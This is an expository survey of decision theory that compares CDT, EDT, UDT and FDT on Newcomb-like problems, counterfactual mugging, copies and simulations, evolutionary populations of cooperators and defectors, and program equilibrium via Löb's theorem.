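The argument for one-boxing also assumes that the simulated agent wants the real agent to get the million. Suppose she wants money only for herself, and simulations are never paid. If she is the simulation, she earns nothing whatever she does. If she is real, two-boxing gets her an extra $1,000. CDT then recommends two-boxing, however confident she is that she is a simulation.

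Cooper and colleagues' model has a single utility function, so a Dorothea who exists only in Theodora's deliberations still wants the real Dorothea to have a short sentence. This is plausible for a simulation of Dorothea, which might well share her concern for the original, but less plausible for an exact copy who is herself a player.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose a player can't tell whether she is player 1 or player 2, and thinks the two are equally likely.

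- If both copies want player 1 to do well, cooperating is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5 more than defecting, so CDT recommends it.
- If each copy wants only its own payoff, cooperating costs her 1 whichever player she is, so CDT recommends defecting.

CDT recommends cooperating in the first case only because the copies share an aim. In the second case, an agent's uncertainty about which copy she is makes no difference, because her aim depends on which copy she is.

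Simulations can lead agents with opposed interests to cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two programs that watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma before they play it for real. Each simulated program cares only about the payoff of its real counterpart. A single simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate, because programs that have watched one know they are real, and so they defect.

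The simulated programs could watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device refuses to run another. However many simulations a program has watched, it can't tell whether it is real, and should be 99% confident that it isn't. Each program can cooperate unless it has seen the other defect in one of the simulations below. A program gains from defecting only if it is real, and if it is simulated, the programs watching it will defect in response. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The programs don't have to be copies, and they cooperate because others will see what they do and can punish them for defecting. As in ordinary repeated games, there are also equilibria in which both always defect, and others in which one program extorts an unfair share from the other.

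## Theories that choose policies

In many of the cases where CDT or EDT undermines itself, the agent would like to commit to a policy in advance, but her theory later recommends departing from it. Several writers have therefore proposed theories on which she should follow the policy it would have been best to commit to, even if she never made the commitment.

### Cohesive, updateless and functional theories

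Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* ranks comprehensive strategies, the functions that assign an act to every decision problem. The value of a strategy s is

V(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) × u₀(w)

where c₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and w is a complete way the world might be. The colon is a placeholder. The evidential version puts a conditional probability there, and the causal version a causal one. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. She doesn't update c₀ when she ranks strategies, but what she has learned still affects what she does, because a strategy can prescribe an umbrella for when she expects rain and none for when she doesn't.

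UDT works in much the same way. Its standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. Beforehand, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $10, while UDT recommends paying. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the two main versions with a prior p that the agent never updates:

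- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the act a that maximises E_p(U | my policy responds to o with a)
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximises E_p(U | my policy is π)

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is why it failed to coordinate the copies with numbered doors. Both formulas use ordinary conditional probabilities, so these versions are evidential.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies theories by whether the agent updates on her observation o, and by what kind of dependence she considers between her choice and the outcome. In the paper's formulas, do(x) means that an outside intervention sets x and changes only what x influences.

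| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | E(U ∣ a, o) | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U ∣ do(a), o), physical causes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | E(U ∣ π) | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U ∣ do(π)), physical causes | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E(U ∣ do(π)), logical dependence too | One box | Cooperate |

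Only EDT and CDT update on the observation. Updateless CDT takes one box because, in this model, the agent's policy physically influences the prediction. It defects against a twin because changing one player's policy doesn't physically change the other's. A version of FDT that did update would take both transparent boxes and still cooperate with a twin. (The table simplifies FDT by letting it choose a whole policy, unlike the original formula.)

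### Why these theories recommend themselves

Suppose an agent's payoff depends only on her policy, and let π_T be the policy that followers of theory T carry out. Adopting T is then worth V(π_T), the value of that policy. A policy-choosing theory selects a policy π* that maximizes V, so V(π_T) ≤ V(π*) for every T, and adopting a rival theory is never worth more than adopting the policy-choosing one. Pettigrew's proof for expected utility theory had to assume that nobody else responds to the agent's choice of theory. Here predictors and copies may respond, as long as they respond only to the policy.

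The argument works only if we use the same V, with the same prior, to select the policy and to judge the theory. An agent who knows the coin landed heads and judges theories by EDT will find that UDT costs her $10. UDT still recommends itself at that moment only because it still uses p.

Passing the test this way is weak evidence that a theory is correct, because a perverse theory that selected the policy with the *lowest* V and ranked theories by the same standard would also recommend itself.

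Meacham adds a technical caution. His definition of self-recommendation covers rules that depend on the agent's current credences and utilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to a rule that uses her initial ones. He therefore gives a second version:

V₂(s) = Σᵢ c(cᵢ) × Σ_w cᵢ(w : s) × u(w)

Here c and u are her current credences and utilities, and each cᵢ is a set of initial credences she now thinks she might have had.

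### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that follows UDT and could rewrite itself would ever want to. They assume that every self-modifying action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They then take any policy that includes self-modifications, replace each one with its imitation, and write the responses that the modification would have caused directly into the policy. The resulting *effective policy* produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

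Their fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues know of no earlier published theorem of this kind for UDT.

They don't find the result very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, which leaves no later self to trust. A realistic agent has to work out what to do as situations arise and can't predict in detail what it will decide. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0. Their first theorem about it assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its responses also looks at least as good individually. This excludes coordination problems, but they admit that it comes close to assuming that the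 agent's decisions are good. A further theorem makes assumptions about the agent's reasoning instead:

- Each self-modification changes just one response and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth as much as merely imitating the modification, if the agent was going to give the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but needn't know which acts this will lead to.
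- It expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best act it could fix now.
- It is certain that the later act that looks best by itself is also best in combination with its best act now.

The proof compares forcing a later act with leaving the choice open. Forcing an act gains the agent nothing, because no act is better than the best one available, which the agent expects to choose anyway.

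The fourth assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also needs sensible probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches".

### Payoffs for holding a theory

Suppose a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", which always selects the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to anyone else. UDT would recommend adopting that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, but not if it rewards or punishes them for what they are predicted to do. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, since it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box. Demski and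 colleagues think it fair to punish agents for walking east, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a stricter condition. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can get a whole population to adopt a theory and wants the highest average utility. CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility *only through the act it leads to*. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a person's theory may also affect the prediction. Suppose the small prize is x, the large prize is z, and the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing is higher by Δ if people follow CDT than if they follow EDT. CDT then does better only if Δ < x/z, and x/z is one in a thousand with the usual prizes.

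In this calculation, Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they lead to the same act, which is close to Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption. So Newcomb's problem is fair if payoffs may depend on the agent's whole policy, including how others predict it, and unfair if they may depend only on the act. A defender of CDT can insist on the stricter condition, but it excludes the cases in which CDT undermines itself.

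Setting the alphabetical predictor aside seems reasonable when comparing theories, because someone could reward or punish the followers of any theory, so such cases don't favour one theory over another. But an agent who expects to meet this predictor should take it into account, and policy-choosing theories are then self-undermining. Milder cases are common, since people care about each other's motives as well as their behaviour, and a simple procedure may take less effort to run than a complicated one that leads to the same acts.

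Schwarz's vengeful demon, who rewards people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's original problem, is a weaker objection to policy-choosing theories than it may seem. The demon responds to what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, and a complete policy covers both that problem and the encounter with the demon. A policy-choosing theory weighs the two problems by how likely the agent is to face each, so if she expects to meet mostly vengeful demons, it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

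### Which prior to use

Meacham considers three candidates for the initial credences. They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to prefer her first credences to her last. He is more attracted to "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. The third candidate is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, updateless decision theorists don't agree about how early the viewpoint should be. It could precede the agent's existence, since others may have examined the agent's design before deciding whether to build it. But an earlier viewpoint includes less knowledge of the world. An agent that updates can usually recover from a bad prior as evidence comes in, while an updateless agent may follow a bad policy forever. Dai's UDT also uses the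 agent's prior beliefs about mathematics, so an early mathematical mistake could have the same effect.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 post by Demski, illustrates the problem with a repeated mugging. A predictor asks the agent for $100 every week because of a single coin toss long ago. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid. If paying once is worthwhile from the prior viewpoint, so is paying every week, and UDT recommends paying forever. Many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish still paying in the hundredth week.

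In another example from the post, the agent's prior gives a 50% probability to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards. UDT now recommends refusing the ordinary counterfactual mugging, because the lizards' rewards count for more. So UDT recommends paying muggers only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the benefit of paying. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, and a broad prior will include plenty of strange ones.

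A defender of UDT can reply that an agent has to trust its own prior, since it considers no other description of the world more accurate. Demski answers that an agent can think another agent's beliefs, or its own later beliefs, are more accurate than its current ones, as long as it doesn't know in detail what those beliefs are. An agent with unlimited computing power could handle this within UDT by choosing a policy that takes the better beliefs into account once it learns them. A limited agent can't work through every possible later state of belief in advance, so it may do better to replace its prior, which would give it a reason to stop following UDT with the old one.

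UDT can also recommend acting on evidence if the predictor takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing those tosses, she should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12, so UDT 1.1 recommends refusing. If the predictor instead averages over everything she might have seen, UDT recommends paying whatever the practice tosses were.

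### Possibilities the agent never considered

No prior can give a sensible probability to something the agent has never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) examines this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or "dare" to keep going. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. He dares if she would respond by swerving, and swerves if she would dare whatever he did. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever he does, and she expects him to swerve.

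Instead he dares, and it occurs to Alice only now that he might be a crazy driver who dares no matter what. Suppose she decides she should have given this possibility a prior probability of ½. Always daring would then have been worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5, while swerving in response to a dare would have been worth −1. Swerving is the better response if this prior probability is above 1/10.

A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the discovery, keeps her policy and crashes into the crazy driver. An "open-minded" one revises her prior to what it should have been and follows the policy it favours, so she swerves. But a sane opponent can exploit this by daring on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0.

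Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always choose the best policy by the revised prior and always avoid such exploitation. They prefer the open-minded rule that chooses the best policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it. Whether this rule recommends itself is an open question. An agent might want to become closed-minded to save computation, to guard against beliefs and preferences it doesn't now endorse, or to make its commitments more effective, since others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

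*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* suggests instead using EDT to choose a policy for the future based on everything the agent now knows. This avoids an ignorant prior if the agent chooses late enough. But EDT often recommends abandoning EDT, and an agent that can modify itself might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing.

### What if the function had a different output?

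An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output. But a deterministic function has only one output for a given input, so to compare two acts, the agent has to suppose that at least one mathematical falsehood is true and work out what else would change.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that we know, at least in principle, how to learn the probabilities that EDT and CDT need. For EDT, we can observe what happens to similar agents who choose each act. For CDT, we can assign acts to such agents at random. FDT needs the effects of changing a function's output everywhere at once, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal them. They therefore think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking gene problem.

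It is also hard to say what depends on a function. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, discusses a series of problems leading from the smoking gene to Newcomb's problem. In one, the gene affects people's decision rule rather than their desire to smoke. FDT apparently still recommends smoking, because other people's decisions make no difference to the smoker, even if they use the same function. The paper challenges anyone who rejects CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem to say where in the series they start to disagree with CDT. A follower of FDT can answer that the disagreement starts when something models the agent's decision function, but then they need an account of what counts as a model. A predictor who uses a questionnaire is a difficult case.

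UDT needs something similar if the agent is uncertain about mathematics. Demski and colleagues start from *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so the policies that look best under them are basically arbitrary. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on these probabilities would lead to a more realistic theorem about trusting one's successors, but they haven't proved one.

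### Agents that are similar but not identical

UDT has an evidential version, which uses the conditional probability P₀(o | π), and a causal version, which uses P₀(o ‖ π). Here ‖ includes logical as well as physical influence, as in FDT. Both versions recommend cooperating with an exact copy. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, SMK (2022) argues that the two versions differ when the players are similar but not identical.

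Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably use different approximations. Suppose each player independently does what the ideal theory recommends with probability r, and initially considers it equally likely that the theory recommends cooperating or defecting. The players then make the same move with probability r² + (1 − r)². With the usual payoffs, the evidential version recommends cooperating if this probability is above 3/4, which requires r to be above about 0.854. If r is 0.9, the players match 82% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting.

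The causal version recommends defecting even if r is 0.99. Each player's approximation depends separately on the ideal theory, so changing the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating.

SMK considers the reply that both players might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems like this one. SMK answers that they would then have to agree exactly on which problems to treat as easy, which is unlikely. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner objects that SMK takes these supposed rules of logical dependence too seriously. Steiner regards them as practical models of what happens when an agent decides, and different agents may build different models. An agent could then treat two very similar approximations as one, but the theory would need a criterion for when this is justified.

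*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes another approach and defines a "degree of functional similarity" between an agent's policy and its environment, which can contain other agents. It argues that the two are always coupled under a Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds that a short program can generate. An agent with this prior can treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents, as the evidential version requires.

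Self-recommendation doesn't settle this dispute. If two similar agents choose their theories separately, each version can recommend itself by its own standard, although followers of the causal version both defect. But if one engineer writes both programs, her decision causes both to have the theory she picks, so the causal version advises her to pick one that makes them cooperate. In that case, the causal version recommends against itself unless she can make the programs identical.

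### Commitment and rational choice

Many critics of FDT accept that being the kind of agent it describes can be advantageous, but deny that such an agent chooses rationally. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, begins from the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy can blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald exposes her, they both suffer, so he is better off paying. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. On this view, Donald has a reason to wish he were irrational, but that doesn't make exposing her rational.

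The critics' favourite example is Will MacAskill's *Bomb*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* gives a version in which the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, it will cover her home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there only if it expected her to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion such cases.

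From the prior viewpoint, a policy of taking the left-hand box has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a horrible death, and one of taking the right-hand box almost certainly means hours of cleaning. Even if the death is a billion times worse than the cleaning, the first policy is far better. FDT therefore recommends taking the box with the bomb in it, a recommendation Schwarz has called "insane". FDT still recommends itself as she looks at the bomb.

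The post suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Decision theory is about which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" is about how to bind our future selves. An agent can commit once to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she later faces the bomb, she takes the left-hand box out of loyalty to her past self, without having to believe this is rational. The author doesn't ultimately accept this view, but thinks it makes the same advice easier to accept.

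On this reading, CDT or EDT can remain the standard of rational choice and recommend the commitment as a useful precaution. But if the standard is CDT, the date of the commitment matters again, because CDT gives the agent no reason to honour it towards predictors who examined her before she made it. The post replies that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough. It could matter a great deal for a program if someone has kept an old copy of its code.

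In the comments, Wei Dai objects that before conceding that we should make our future selves irrational, we should rule out a more elegant account on which people should do what is rational at all times. The author replies that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments. Another commenter thinks that someone who actually faces the bomb shouldn't follow FDT, but finds one argument for taking the left-hand box at least understandable: someone who sees the bomb is probably the predictor's simulation, and can spare the real person the cleaning. The argument works only if the predictor uses simulations and the simulated person cares about the real one.

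Meacham discusses a more general complaint, that an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. He thinks we should judge cohesive decision theory by how well its recommendations fit our intuitions about cases. By that standard, *Bomb* counts against the theory, even if its recommendations fit our intuitions about other cases.

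Meacham also acknowledges that his theory gives bad advice to an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she didn't drink. The theory ranks each strategy on the assumption that she will carry out all of it, so going and not drinking ranks highest. It therefore recommends going, even though she expects to start drinking once she is there.

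## Adoption when others may choose differently

Most agents someone meets are not copies of her and may have adopted a different theory. Adopting a theory is then a move in a game, and its value depends on which theories the others have adopted, whether they can tell which one she has adopted, and how they respond.

The first case is a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Nobody can tell what kind of agent anyone else is. If a share c of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 2c − 1 and a defector expects 2c, the same values CDT calculates for playing a copy that cooperates with probability c. Defecting therefore always pays 1 more than cooperating. The average payoff is c, so the population does better when more of its members cooperate, even though no member gains by cooperating herself.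 A newcomer's choice of theory doesn't change c, so CDT recommends that she adopt a theory that defects, such as CDT itself. EDT recommends the same if her choice is no evidence about anyone else's.

If kinds of agent that earn more become more common, the cooperators die out. Skyrms (2007) points out that cultural evolution and social learning can follow the same dynamics as genetic evolution. Machine-learning training can also favour whatever earns more.

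### A few causal agents among many cooperators

Wei Dai used a population of this kind to raise a puzzle for theories that cooperate with copies. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT* gives a version in which 99 agents follow logical decision theory (LDT) and one follows CDT. LDT is a family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. Everyone plays everyone else once, and nobody knows who the CDT agent is.

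The LDT agents all make the same choice. If they cooperate, each gets 98 × 1 − 1 = 97, and if they defect, each gets 0, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects against all 99 of them and gets 198.

More generally, suppose that a share s of an agent's possible opponents will make the same move as she does, and that the rest will defect whatever she does. Cooperating is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 to her, and defecting is worth 0. If she takes correlation into account, as LDT agents do, she should therefore cooperate when s is above 1/2. The CDT agents around her then get 2s, 1 more than she does, so a CDT minority benefits from an LDT majority. When s is below 1/2, she defects and everyone gets 0, so an LDT minority gains nothing from a CDT majority.

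If the more successful kind spreads, CDT agents become more common until s falls to 1/2. If the LDT agents know how common they are, they then start to defect too, which ends both CDT's lead and the remaining cooperation.

The Arbital page gives two replies in defense of LDT. The first introduces LDT-Prime, an agent with a slightly different algorithm that doesn't treat its choice as correlated with the others' choices. LDT-Prime would also defect, and would do as well as CDT in the tournament and better in other Newcomb-like problems. The CDT agent's advantage therefore comes only from being uncorrelated with a cooperative majority.

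The second reply is that the tournament is unfair. Suppose that an LDT agent and a CDT agent each find a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a perfect predictor bombed an orphanage if it predicted that LDT's output in this situation would be to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill. The CDT agent takes it and thinks the LDT agent is foolish, because under CDT the two agents have the same options. Under LDT their options differ, because the bombing depended only on the LDT agent's output. Similarly, the two contestants in the tournament face different problems, because 98 opponents will mirror one of them and not the other.

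This reply is consistent, but each side uses its own standard of fairness. The Arbital page concedes that the tournament looks fairly natural, and that such cases refute the general claim that LDT agents end up rich in every fair problem where CDT agents do, and in others too. A commenter replied that the LDT agents aren't losing anything, since they would do worse by defecting. That is right if they only want a high payoff for themselves, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't yet chosen a theory and could join the tournament as either kind of agent. Facing 98 LDT agents, she would get 98 by following LDT and 196 by following CDT.

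Both theories can nevertheless recommend themselves here. CDT recommends itself because switching to LDT would lower its follower's payoff by 1 per game. LDT recommends itself if all its followers are considering the same switch, because they would all get 0 after switching to CDT. But if just one of them can switch unnoticed, and her decision is no evidence of what the rest will do, LDT recommends that she adopt a theory that defects.

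### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can do better if they tend to meet one another. Suppose that with probability a an agent's partner is of the same kind as she is, and otherwise comes at random from the whole population. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability a + (1 − a)c, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − a)c. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 and one's own costs 1, so the payoffs are:

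- Cooperator: 2a + 2(1 − a)c − 1
- Defector: 2(1 − a)c

The difference is 2a − 1, so cooperators earn more if a is above 1/2, however rare they are. This is the same condition as the 3/4 matching threshold for imperfect copies.

This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. An altruistic trait spreads if rb > k, where k is what the altruist loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness here is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the probability that a non-altruist's partner is one. In this game, b = 2, k = 1 and r = a. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so altruism between them would neither spread nor decline.

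The condition doesn't depend on c because the costs and benefits are additive. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 2, the cooperators' advantage is 2a − 1 − 2(1 − a)c, which shrinks as they become more common. With a = 0.6, the population settles at 25% cooperators.

Skyrms (2002) gives the general formula for the fitness of a strategy B when pairing isn't random:

Fitness(B) = Σ P(Aᵢ | B) × Fit(B, Aᵢ)

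Here P(Aᵢ | B) is the probability that a player of B meets strategy Aᵢ, and Fit(B, Aᵢ) is B's payoff in that encounter. The formula is EDT's with fitness in place of utility. Skyrms argues in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of EDT, provides the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters.

The formula gives the average fitness of each kind but not the reason for it, so it is not enough to conclude that evolution vindicates EDT. In the smoking-gene problem, smokers would also have low fitness, although none of them would gain by quitting.

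CDT's advice to an agent choosing whether to become a cooperator or a defector depends on what causes the assortment. If people seek out partners whom they have seen cooperate, becoming a cooperator gets her better partners, and CDT recommends it when a is above 1/2. But if cooperators meet each other only because relatives live close together, becoming a defector doesn't make her relatives any less cooperative. CDT then recommends becoming a defector, even though cooperators do better on average. EDT recommends becoming a cooperator if she takes her choice as evidence of what her relatives are like.

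### FDT in a simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population of 10,000 agents, divided equally into cooperators, who always cooperate, defectors, who always defect and stand in for followers of CDT, and FDT agents. The FDT agents choose how to respond to a signal about the other player's type. The signal is correct 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to show either wrong type.

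The payoffs were 10, 7, 4 and 1. In each generation the agents played 100 rounds in random pairs. The program then copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a new type at random. Agents with higher earnings were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed.

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6. An FDT agent that sees the signal "FDT" reasons that any FDT agent seeing the same signal will make the same move. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the other player is more than 50% likely to be such an agent. At the start the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so FDT agents cooperate on this signal and defect on the other two signals. In the first generation, their expected payoff per game is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

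FDT came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors, but at about 65% accuracy they eventually took over. The calculation above explains the difference. Once the cooperators are gone and the other two types are equally common, the probability of facing a linked partner is 0.45 if the signal is 60% accurate and 0.51 if it is 65% accurate.

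FDT also won when defectors started with a large majority, but only with mutation. With selection alone, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one. Mutation assigned types at random, so it pushed the population towards equal numbers whatever the agents earned. Topper reports that the FDT agents started cooperating with one another at around the time the two types became equally common.

Topper also concludes that a population of FDT agents can't be invaded. This is true of the types in the simulation, but none of them is a defector that gives off the FDT signal. Among FDT agents, such a mimic would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game, while the FDT agents get 6.7 from each other. The mimic is in the same position as Dai's unrecognised CDT agent. The simulation therefore shows that reasoning about correlation is advantageous when agents can recognise their own kind and nobody can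 fake the signal.

In a second simulation, 3,000 agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 1,000 and 10,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. On average, one-boxing is worth 9,910 and two-boxing 1,100. FDT took over quickly, even when all the agents started with CDT. A single FDT agent can do well here because it needs only a good predictor, not other FDT agents as in the prisoner's dilemma. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT came to dominate in three of six runs. When the predictor is poor or the prizes are close in size, FDT takes both boxes, as CDT does.

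A third simulation used a guessing game in which players try to name two thirds of the average guess. FDT and CDT settled at about 78% and 22%. This result is weak evidence about the theories, because Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when estimating the average, and an agent can follow CDT and still predict what her copies will do. Topper acknowledges that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow.

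The study did not include EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, EDT agents would probably have behaved like the FDT agents, since an agent's own response to a signal is evidence of how similar agents respond to it.

### Adopting a theory in plain view

Topper's agents can't choose their type, but an agent who can has a causal reason to become cooperative if others will notice and treat her better for it. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea. In his terms, a *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else, while a *straightforward maximiser* defects whenever doing so benefits her.

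Suppose that everyone reads everyone else's disposition correctly with probability t, and that a share s of the population are constrained maximisers. The rest always defect. A newcomer can expect:

- As a constrained maximiser: s × t − (1 − s) × (1 − t)
- As a straightforward maximiser: s × 2(1 − t)

In the first line, two constrained maximisers have probability t of each giving up 1 and receiving 2, a net gain of 1, so each expects t. A constrained maximiser who mistakes a defector for another constrained maximiser loses 1. In the second line, the defector gains 2 whenever a constrained maximiser makes this mistake.

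Constrained maximisation is the better disposition if s > (1 − t)/(2t − 1), where s is the share of constrained maximisers in the population and t is the probability that people read each other correctly. If people read each other correctly 90% of the time, constrained maximisers need to make up more than an eighth of the population. At 75% they need to make up more than half, and at two thirds or below the disposition is never better. If everyone reads everyone perfectly, it is better whenever anyone else has it.

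When this condition holds, CDT recommends adopting the disposition, because doing so causes other people to cooperate. But the change must last, because anyone who reads dispositions accurately would foresee a return to CDT when it is time to act.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out how readable people need to be, but found that it still arguably applies only to a single chooser who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has the same limitation, because it takes s as given. If everyone chooses at once and expects hardly anyone to become a constrained maximiser, CDT advises each of them not to become one.

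### Programs that read each other

In the setting Moshe Tennenholtz named *program equilibrium* in 2004, each player submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

The earliest cooperative solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 1. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0.

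CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee independently invented it in the 1980s, but Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so their versions would have defected against each other. Different groups of players might also settle on different versions, and LaVictoire and colleagues compare the result to all-out war between cliques.

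A program could simulate the other program to see what it does, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish. LaVictoire and colleagues' FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can exploit it.

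Two FairBots might seem bound to defect, since each is waiting for the other. But they cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It states that if a proof system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. Then:

1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
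2. If "A and B" is provable, so are A and B separately, and by step 1 both are true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 just by examining the two programs. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs need not share source code, a programming language or even a proof system. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 1 when it could have got 2 by defecting. PrudentBot is more selective and cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger proof system, that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

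FairBot and PrudentBot look for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters cooperate if k is large enough. The same is true of two quite different programs, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

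A simpler design uses simulation but avoids the endless regress. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs eventually stop and cooperate. With the usual payoffs, a player who submits DefectBot against this program gets 2ε, while submitting the same kind of program gets her 1, which is better if ε is below 1/2.

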